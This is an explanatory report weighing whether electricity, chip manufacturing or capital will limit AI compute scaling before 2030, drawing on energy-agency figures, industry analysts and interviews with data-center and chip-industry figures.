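# Whether electricity will limit AI scaling before chips or capital

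## How chips, power and money combine in an AI data center

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems largely by using more computation, a practice called scaling. The computation takes place in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Some of it is used for training, which produces a model by adjusting its parameters, and some for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both have grown so fast that builders now compete for chips, electricity and capital, and people who study the industry disagree about which will run short first between now and 2030.

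The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital were all tight in 2026. That is a fair picture of the market, but it doesn't show which shortage limits how fast AI can scale.

Chips, power and a finished building are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. The usual common measure is the gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, a rate of electricity use. In that unit, the computing a company can run is the smallest of the three amounts it holds:

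usable capacity = min(chips, power, buildings)

Suppose a company has enough chips to draw 1 GW, buildings that can support 0.9 GW, and 0.7 GW of electricity. It can run only 0.7 GW of chips. The other 0.3 GW sits in storage and loses value as newer chips come out. Electricity is this company's binding constraint, meaning the only input that would raise output now if the company had more of it. Another 0.2 GW of electricity would let the company run 0.9 GW of chips, at which point buildings would become the binding constraint.

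The shadow price of an input is what one more unit would be worth to the user. For the company above, the shadow price of another chip is zero, whatever the manufacturer charges, while that of another megawatt is all the income that a megawatt of idle chips could earn. This can far exceed the market price of the electricity.

Companies have a little more flexibility than the formula allows, because a company short of power can get more computation from the same supply by replacing old chips. Newer chips do more computation per second for each watt they draw, and *AI energy use*, a running collection by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Over a few months, though, the proportions are close to fixed.

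Money pays for the chips and power. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital expenditure (capex, spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) in 2025, and the IEA expected a further rise of 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer cover this spending from their own balance sheets, so how fast they build now also depends on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

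### Which shortage, where and when

People who name different bottlenecks are often answering different questions. Press coverage of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, shows this. Tom's Hardware wrote in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that "the real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids". Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* quotes the IEA as placing chip packaging and memory chips alongside power equipment among the worst bottlenecks. Both readings have some support, because the IEA described both particular regions whose grids cannot carry the planned load and supply chains that slow the industry everywhere.

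The main constraint on AI scaling changes over time. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, described the main shortage as shifting from chip packaging to power and data centers and then back to chips. He expects chips to remain the main shortage as 2030 approaches. Power could therefore have caused the delays of 2025 even if chips set the limit in 2029.

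A single company can also run short of something the industry has in reserve. According to Patel, Google could not get enough of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to fill its data centers because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, had almost nothing left to sell for 2026. In the same period, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing capacity, sometimes delivered less than promised because data centers were behind schedule. Anthropic had signed fewer contracts for computing than OpenAI, so when its revenue jumped, it had to look for capacity late, among providers it would have rejected earlier.

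Power limits also depend on location. Demand from planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak load that the local grids can now support, as Asianet Newsable reported from the IEA's outlook. This limits the world's supply of computing only if builders cannot go elsewhere. A limit at one site also need not limit a company's total computing. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, while training a frontier model might take 10 GW by the end of the decade. A company could have far more than 10 GW across all its sites and still have no single site that could power such a run.

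Shortages also differ in whether money can end them. In early 2026, some AI companies outbid other customers for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, by signing contracts at as much as $2.40 an hour, when Patel estimates that the chip costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy. Those companies got their chips, but the industry's total supply did not grow. Spending more helps the industry as a whole when a more expensive substitute exists. Patel gives the example of a builder who cannot get an efficient gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity but can pay up to $3,500 for less efficient generating equipment and still come out ahead.

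Other shortages can only be resolved with time. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post on the agency's findings, gives lead times (the wait between ordering an input and being able to use it) of two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, to last at least through the end of 2027. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, Patel says, while Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. Chip factories also depend on ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML can make about 70 of these machines a year, and Patel doubts that it could get much past 100 by 2030 even if it expanded aggressively. Earlier payment might have prevented some of these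 waits, which is why Google has put down deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

Granting permission could end other shortages. Interconnection is the study, approval and building work required before a large user or a power plant can connect to the grid. More than 2,500 GW of projects were stalled in connection queues worldwide in early 2026, according to WAM's *IEA: Global electricity demand to surge by 2030* (2026), and the IEA estimated that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. The queues include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so the total doesn't measure AI's demand. Some governments have begun to change the rules to favor more credible applications, projects that bring their own power and data centers that can run flexibly, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor*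 (2026). A single connection can require a fee, an approval and a transformer that won't arrive for two years.

### One gigawatt, from the chip to the power plant

A gigawatt of AI computing can mean different amounts of electricity, depending on what is counted. Patel counts critical IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses in transmission and conversion. Adding those turns 1 GW of critical IT power into a facility load of 1.2 to 1.3 GW.

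Generating capacity must exceed that load because plants break down and need maintenance. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the Northeast, aims for roughly 20% more capacity than peak demand, which brings the requirement to between 1.4 and 1.6 GW. Patel adds that PJM models turbines at only 90% of their rated output. If that allowance comes on top of the reserve, the requirement is 1.6 to 1.7 GW. A data center that relies on on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, cannot draw on other plants when its own fails. The IEA estimates that on-site gas capacity must exceed demand by 30 to 70%, which means roughly 1.6 to 2.2 GW of plant for the same gigawatt of computing.

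Dylan Patel estimates that building a gigawatt of data center capacity, chips included, costs roughly $50 billion. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the yearly cost of renting that gigawatt at $10 to $13 billion, and Dylan Patel used roughly $10 billion. These figures are only roughly consistent. Spread evenly over five years, the lifetime Dylan Patel assumes for a chip, $50 billion comes to $10 billion a year, so a $10 billion rent would leave nothing for electricity or profit. But buildings and power equipment outlast the chips, so the true yearly cost of the assets is somewhat lower.

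Electricity costs much less than the rent. A data center that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), that costs about $526 million, or 4 to 5% of the rent.

A different calculation can easily give a higher share, mostly because of what it includes. The bill above leaves out cooling and losses, and it assumes the price a large buyer with a good contract might pay. In Ostrovsky's chart, the average US price ranged from roughly $150 to $200 per MWh in constant dollars between 2000 and 2024. The table shows how changing each of these assumptions affects the share.

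| Electricity counted | Price per MWh | Yearly bill | Share of a $10–13 billion rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment only, 8.76 TWh | $60 | $526 million | 4–5% |
| Whole facility, 10.5–11.4 TWh | $60 | $630–680 million | 5–7% |
| Whole facility, 10.5–11.4 TWh | $150–200 | $1.6–2.3 billion | 12–23% |

Patel's figures for the H100 match the middle row. He says an hour on that chip would cost $1.50 instead of $1.40 if the price of power doubled, so electricity accounts for about ten cents of the current cost, or 7%. The share also depends on which costs are counted. Electricity's share is much larger if an analyst counts only running costs and treats the chips as already paid for, because chips are the biggest expense. For a company deciding whether to build, 5 to 7% is the more useful range, because the company still has to buy the chips.

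The same numbers give the shadow price of electricity, which is the value of an extra MWh when the chips and the building are ready and only power is missing. Each MWh delivered to the facility would then make possible about $900 to $1,200 of rental income, some 15 to 20 times the assumed market price, ignoring staff, spare parts and other running costs. A builder in that position could readily pay several times the usual rate. Ostrovsky concludes, optimistically, that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power as well. That seems right about price, but it does not show that the power will arrive on time. The case for an electricity bottleneck is mostly about delay, and a higher offer cannot secure a turbine that has not yet been built.

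### How much AI power capacity exists today

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power at the same time would take about 30 GW, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The researchers multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the facility. Actual consumption is lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once. The chip count also omits some smaller manufacturers and extrapolates part of the last quarter.

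Smaller figures for the same chips usually leave out the overhead. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives over 10 GW for the hardware alone. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, an article on Stanford University's AI Index 2026, gives 11.8 GW for the chips and 29.6 GW in total. The total is 2.5 times the chip figure, which matches Epoch AI's multiplier, so the Stanford numbers are probably the same estimate, not an independent check.

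The *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the current capacity of all data centers at 120 GW and projects that it will double by 2030. Nearly 80% of today's capacity is in China, the European Union and the United States, according to Portfolio. Totals from the research firm Gartner are similar, at 104 GW for 2025 and 132 GW for 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner*. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for AI would be a little over a quarter of Gartner's 2025 total.

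However, capacity is a poor guide to consumption. Gartner's figure of 447 TWh for 2025 equals an average draw of 51 GW, about half of the capacity it counted. The IEA says this is partly because operators fill new data centers with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. If AI data centers also run below their full rating, the power bills in the table are too high and electricity's share of cost is even lower.

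The IEA also tracks 93 large, purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if the owners finish everything under way. The 17 GW is well below Epoch AI's 30 GW, presumably because many AI chips are in smaller or mixed-use data centers that the survey leaves out.

Epoch AI's figure is nearly a year old. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that Epoch AI's count had reached about 20 million AI chips by the summer of 2026, with a doubling expected roughly every nine months. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Dividing that by a 40%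 gain in performance per watt suggests that the power requirement grew about 1.9-fold. At that rate, the 30 GW of late 2025 would have become roughly 40 GW by mid-2026. This is a rough extrapolation, because the 40% describes successive generations of hardware and the installed stock includes many older chips.

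## The case that electricity runs short first

People who expect electricity to limit AI before chips do usually reason from four premises:

1. The output of AI chips grows exponentially.
2. Outside China, the electricity that data centers can actually get grows slowly.
3. The equipment and approvals that would speed it up take years to obtain.
4. Substitutes for the grid cannot fill the gap by 2030.

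If all four premises hold, companies will soon own chips that they cannot run, and electricity will be the binding constraint. The premises concern rates of growth, so they don't establish when this will happen, and people who make the argument have given different dates.

### Who makes the argument

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this case most fully. It argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity, and care less about the price of power, land or even access to the best chips. For example, Elon Musk's xAI rented road-portable gas generators for its Memphis data center because a grid connection would have taken too long, even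 though their unit cost was much higher than that of a large grid-connected plant. CSIS also states that hyperscalers could not power the chips they already had, but gives no count. OpenAI funded the paper and would benefit from the faster permits it recommends.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the same problem at his company in late 2025. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that his biggest issue was power and that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) took this as an admission that Microsoft could not power its own data centers. But Nadella also spoke of getting "the builds done fast enough close to power", and said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to receive chips. Delays by either the utility or the electricians can hold up a shell. His remark is good evidence that Microsoft was not short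 of chips at the time, but weaker evidence that electricity alone was holding it back.

Elon Musk made the boldest forecast, saying at Davos in January 2026 that the industry would soon, "maybe even later this year", produce more chips than it could turn on (Rogelberg 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*). He gave his reasons two weeks later in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk*. He said that chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is close to flat, that utilities take a year just to study a connection, and that manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines through 2030. He guessed that owners of large clusters would be accumulating chips they could not power towards the end of 2026.

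Musk bases part of his case on building a gigawatt of power for xAI. He says newcomers only multiply a chip's rated power by some factor. xAI adds 40% for cooling on the hottest day, and 20 to 25% on top of that for generators that are down for service. Together these allowances bring the required generating capacity to about 1.7 times the computing load, near the low end of the range implied by the IEA's figures for on-site gas. He estimates that a gigawatt of generating capacity supports about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip.

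Musk expects power to be the limit until computing moves into orbit, and chips to be the limit after that. But he also told Dwarkesh Patel that he had booked all the chip production he could get and that a new factory needs five years to reach high-volume output. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, because his company SpaceX would launch the orbital data centers.

Gartner (2026) stated in June that power availability now constrains AI capacity, and that grid supply will fall short of what new data centers need as their consumption passes 1,200 TWh in 2030. Gartner (2024) had predicted that power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027, but the 2026 release gives no percentage to check that forecast against. In the 2026 release, Gartner also expected data center consumption to grow 26% that year, up from 15.5% in 2025. Power could still be a constraint despite this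 faster growth if companies wanted to expand even faster. But Gartner doesn't estimate how much more computing companies would have installed with more electricity, which it would need to do to show that power is the constraint.

### How slowly power is growing

The first premise holds for the recent past, because Epoch AI's chip counts imply that the chips' power needs nearly doubled in a year. The second premise is harder to assess, as it depends on which electricity one counts.

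US electricity consumption has barely grown since 2007. Generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of CSIS's paper, to 1,318 GW, but that is nameplate capacity, the most that plants could produce in ideal conditions. Grid operators plan with effective capacity, which allows for how likely each type of plant is to be available when demand peaks. PJM credits nuclear plants with 95% of their nameplate capacity, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. At those ratings, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar, and the record 30 GW of solar that US developers added in 2024 counts as about 4 GW.

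CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010 and might have fallen. CSIS acknowledges that the adjustment is rough, because each operator rates plants differently. It concludes that the country has essentially no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data center demand therefore requires a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

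Still, the supply to data centers can grow quickly while the national total stays nearly flat. Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, only 4.4% of US electricity, so a 30% increase in a year would add just 1.3% to national demand. S&P Global (2026) forecast in May that data centers' use of grid power would rise during 2026 by 36% in Texas, to 13.5 GW, and by more than 50% in both Ohio and Iowa. Musk's contrast between exponential growth in chips and flat electricity is therefore misleading, at least for now, because it compares chips for AI with electricity for all uses.

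CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 80 GW of data center capacity could come online in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year, about a fifth of the electricity the country used in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies to Musk that flat electricity output is a policy choice. The historical record supports him, since US consumption rose by about 800 TWh in the decade between 1982 and 1991, and developers built over 220 GW of gas plants in the five years from 2001. But a change of policy in 2026 would do little for a data center due to open in 2027.

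### Waiting for connections and equipment

The third premise has the strongest evidence. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median US power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. The grid operator first models how a new plant would affect the grid at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes a second price. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility starts on the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months, before most of the construction had begun.

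Much of the delay comes from other applicants. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000, and when a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Long waits encourage developers to file more speculative requests, which makes the queue longer.

Those medians are for power plants. Data centers apply through a separate queue, where waits can be longer in crowded markets. CSIS gives up to seven years for Northern Virginia, and *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. But these are the worst places, and a developer who only needs a site for training can look elsewhere.

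Equipment adds its own delay, which can exceed the two to three years the IEA gives for transformers. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for Reinhausen's tap-changer bushings, a small part that manufacturers need to deliver large transformers. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. Hitachi Energy announced a new US factory in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Buyers now pay in advance to hold a place in line, which helps the richest companies but doesn't produce more transformers in the meantime.

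The fourth premise depends mostly on whether developers can get enough gas turbines and other on-site generators. The remaining substitutes would provide little power or arrive late. CSIS lists three possible nuclear restarts that would provide about 2.2 GW in total, and upgrades to existing reactors that might provide another 3 GW. A new large reactor would take at least six years. Solar panels and batteries are quicker to install, but Musk says that US tariffs and permits limit how fast he could use them on the ground.

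### Too little generation or too few connections

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. Regulators can do a lot about a shortage of connections by changing the rules, whereas a shortage of generation requires building plants or keeping old ones open.

Works in Progress proposes two changes to the rules. Grid operators could auction places in a faster queue, so that the most valuable projects no longer wait behind speculative ones. They could also let a plant connect before the utility finishes the upgrades, as long as the plant switches off when the grid is full. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, already does this by default, which helps explain why projects move through its queue faster than through any other in the country.

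But there are also signs of a generation shortage. Works in Progress itself notes that PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028. According to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that utilities in PJM had committed to serve three times as much demand from large users as the likely new generation could support. Nationally, 58% of such commitments came from utilities that own only the wires and have no duty to secure generation, so a data center could sign for a connection with one of them without anyone having agreed to build a plant to supply it.

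The shortages of generation and grid connections are linked, because new power plants also need connections. Musk puts US generating capacity at over 1,000 GW and average use at 500 GW, so much of the capacity is unused outside peak hours. A data center that can shut down or run on batteries during peak hours mainly needs a connection, while one that draws full power from the grid at all times also needs new generation. The power available therefore depends partly on how willing AI companies are to cut their grid use at peak hours.

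### The capacity planned for 2026

The most widely repeated evidence for a power bottleneck is the claim that up to half of the data centers planned for 2026 would be late. It comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks 777 large data centers announced since 2024. In March the firm predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would probably not come online by the end of the year. At least 16 GW was due across about 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

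That was a forecast. For 2025, Sightline Climate counted actual delays and found that 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Developers still added nearly 6 GW that year, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. TechSpot applied the 30 to 50% to the United States alone and wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled", but Latitude Media reported that Sightline Climate had found only nine cancellations. In late July, the claim appeared again in the headline of *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026).

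Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute both Sightline Climate's numbers and the headlines. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that many of the supposedly delayed projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast by only about 1% for North American data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented facilities. SemiAnalysis sells a rival data set, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline Climate's, but its point about unrealistic announcements is persuasive.

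SemiAnalysis's stable forecast doesn't show that power is plentiful, because the firm assigns speculative projects to 2028 or later from the start. If scarce power is one reason those projects cannot open sooner, the forecast already includes the shortage and would not change because of it. Sightline Climate measures delay against what developers promised, and SemiAnalysis measures it against its own expectations, so neither measures how much capacity would exist if electricity were easy to get.

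### What made projects late

An analyst at Sightline Climate told Latitude Media that delays came from power constraints, equipment and labor shortages, and local opposition, and were worst among smaller and newer developers. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) reported in September that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

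Knuhtsen and colleagues describe data center delays with varied causes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical equipment took longer to install than the building took to construct. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific fell behind because of permits, bad weather, construction problems and changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. Neither company seems to have been waiting mainly for electricity.

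Power caused the delay in the third case, Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico. Oracle planned to run the site on its own gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines would stay under the emissions limit in the permit applications. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas, but the New Mexico State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. More generators would not have solved the problem, because the company lacked permission to bring in fuel.

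Lack of finance explains some of the other delays. Many early projects have no funding, no customer and no equipment on order, so the grid can appear to be holding up a project that nobody was ready to build. This makes the share of projects that slip a poor measure of the electricity shortage. xAI's use of temporary generators in Memphis is better evidence, because the company paid far more for them than grid power would have cost and must have expected to lose even more by waiting.

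### Texas requests and local moratoria

Speculative applications are most visible in Texas. By October 2025, data centers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of demand to ERCOT's grid, according to Works in Progress. By April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requests to be phantom demand from projects that will never be built. That would leave roughly 45 GW of credible data center requests, still more than three times the 13.5 GW that S&P Global expected Texas data centers to draw in 2026.

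Texas has tried to remove the weaker applications. Under a state law, Senate Bill 6, applicants must prove control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory cuts in their power use. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings began to slow after the law took effect. Such stricter rules can lengthen the process for an individual applicant while helping serious projects as a group.

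Local moratoria freeze permits for new data centers. They stem from decisions by voters and officials more than from any physical limit, though grid strain is one of the complaints behind them. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills and at least four Indiana counties had enacted a freeze. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these measures had almost no effect on capacity due in 2026. The Indiana counties had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Developers who meet resistance often move to a county with less opposition, so a moratorium tends to delay them without reducing the total they build.

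That reassurance looked weaker by November. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the US midterm elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Texas and Ohio have the most planned capacity of any states, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*, so developers would find restrictions there much harder to avoid. The capacity at risk may still be built, however. Only about 40% of the projects in Wood Mackenzie's national count were under active development, and many of the others would probably never have opened anyway.

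### Musk's forecast at the end of 2026

By mid-November 2026, Musk's forecast had probably not come true in its general form. This is hard to check directly because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage. But if unpowered chips were piling up across the industry, buyers should have become less eager for new ones. Instead, the IEA's November outlook still placed chip packaging and memory among the worst bottlenecks, alongside power equipment. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company might keep buying scarce chips for buildings it expects to open later.

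Figures for electricity use also give little support to the forecast. Gartner expected AI servers to use 84% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, which is close to the growth rate of the power required to run all AI chips. If a rising share of chips sat unplugged, electricity use would grow more slowly than that requirement. But Gartner made this projection in June and probably based it on server sales, in which case it simply assumed that the servers would be running. The IEA's satellite survey is more direct evidence, and it shows that large AI sites grew rapidly up to September 2026.

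Musk may still be right about particular places. Rogelberg reports that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, may stand empty for years while they wait for electricity. Nadella's chips in inventory were a similar case. Musk also called his date a guess. The mismatch he described could still appear later in the decade as data centers take a larger share of the grid, if chip production keeps growing at its recent rate.

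## The case that chips run short first

Patel expects roughly the reverse of Musk's forecast. He thinks companies will find a way to power the chips they can buy, but won't be able to buy enough of them, because a chip factory, or fab, takes far longer to build than a data center, and the machines inside it also have long lead times. Power equipment, such as transformers and turbines, can take just as long to get. Patel replies that a builder who can't get one kind of generator can buy another, while a chipmaker has almost no alternatives.

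### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Fabs make chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. An AI chip needs two kinds of wafer. Logic wafers carry the processors that do the arithmetic, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The industry labels each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Memory wafers carry DRAM, the working memory that holds a model's parameters while the processor uses them.

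Ordinary DRAM is too slow to keep an AI processor busy, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack it into HBM. Patel calculates that one HBM stack on Rubin, the chip generation Nvidia scheduled for late 2026, moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second. But a wafer of HBM stores only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

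The last stage is advanced packaging, which joins the processors and the HBM into a single unit. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's method, CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging delays the finished chip. According to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ talebi çip arzını aştı*, Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said in October 2026 that her company now plans all of these with its suppliers three to five years ahead, up from one or two.

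Logic and memory fabs both depend on lithography machines. These shine light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating to print one layer of the chip's pattern. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 layers, and roughly 20 of them are so fine that only ASML's EUV machines can print them.

### How the shortage moved back to chips

Patel says the bottleneck moved from packaging to power and then back to chips because some supplies are harder to expand than others. Suppliers of packaging, power and data centers started almost from nothing, but they caught up fairly quickly because their work is much simpler than making chips. Meanwhile, chipmakers could increase output for AI without many new fabs by moving existing capacity over from phones and personal computers. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and Patel says there is no more capacity to move.

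That last claim is too strong for memory. Patel himself estimates that consumer devices still use more than half of all memory. He expects high prices to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. AI companies would get much of the memory those phones would have used. But phone makers' memory use would fall by a smaller percentage than sales, because the steepest cuts would be in cheap phones, which contain less memory.

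Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Demand for memory then grew as AI models began to work through longer texts, but prices took about a year to respond, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start construction. Patel therefore expects no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, clean-room space for chipmaking machines is the scarcest resource.

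SK Hynix's first US plant for packaging HBM shows how long such projects take. The company broke ground in Indiana in 2026, plans to open the clean room in the second half of 2028, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030*.

Patel expects ASML to be the limit by 2028 or 2029, because its machines are hard to make in larger numbers. The light source fires a laser three times at each droplet of molten tin to produce EUV light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus this light, and each machine needs about 18. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. ASML tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months reassembling it.

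The EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so a lack of money doesn't explain the limit. If EUV machines become the binding constraint, an additional machine will be worth far more than ASML charges for it. Patel argues that output is low because each supplier in the chain expects less demand than its customer does, and because suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly.

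### How many gigawatts the EUV machines allow

In March 2026, Patel worked out how much AI computing ASML's machines could support by 2030. Filling a gigawatt of critical IT power with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million altogether. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million exposures, which implies an average of about five for each 5 nm or DRAM wafer.

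He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over a year, that gives

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures per machine

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per GW. Chipmakers already owned 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026. He adds 70 for that year, 80 for 2027 and gradually more until ASML makes 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. At 3.5 machines per GW, that would be enough to make chips for 200 GW a year.

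That is seven to ten times the 20 to 30 GW a year that Patel says the industry was adding in early 2026, and at his price per gigawatt it would cost $10 trillion a year. Sam Altman's goal for OpenAI of a gigawatt a week in 2030 would use about a quarter of that capacity. So the calculation gives a ceiling for the end of the decade and doesn't show that EUV machines limit AI today. The ceiling also depends heavily on a few assumptions.

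The most important assumption is that every machine is used only for AI. Patel says this is false, because phones, personal computers and ordinary servers also need chips from these machines. If AI gets half of the machines' time, the ceiling falls to 100 GW.

The assumed speed of the machines matters even more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. That is about three times the speed Patel uses. Older machines are slower, and fabs probably don't reach the rated speed in daily production, but he doesn't explain the gap. For simplicity, he also leaves out future gains in speed.

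Patel's forecast of ASML's output is already out of date. ASML (2026) announced in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Both increases would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028, two years before Patel expected it to pass 100. The change has little effect on his result, because chipmakers already have much of the 2030 fleet or will receive it by 2027.

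| Assumption | Machines by 2030 | Machines per GW | Chips for AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 700 | 3.5 | 200 GW |
| AI gets half of the machine time | 700 | 3.5 | 100 GW |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | 730–780 | 3.5 | 210–220 GW |
| ASML also adds 30% in both 2029 and 2030 | 840–890 | 3.5 | 240–250 GW |
| Every machine exposes 230 wafers an hour | 700 | 1.1 | over 600 GW |

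If EUV machines run at close to their rated speed, they are unlikely to be the limit in 2030, but chips could still run short because fabs might not grow fast enough to use the machines. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for 35 to 38 GW of Rubin chips a year if TSMC made nothing else at 3 nm. Making 200 GW of chips a year would take more than 900,000 wafers a month, over five times as many. Patel notes that no company yet makes a million wafers a month with any one process.

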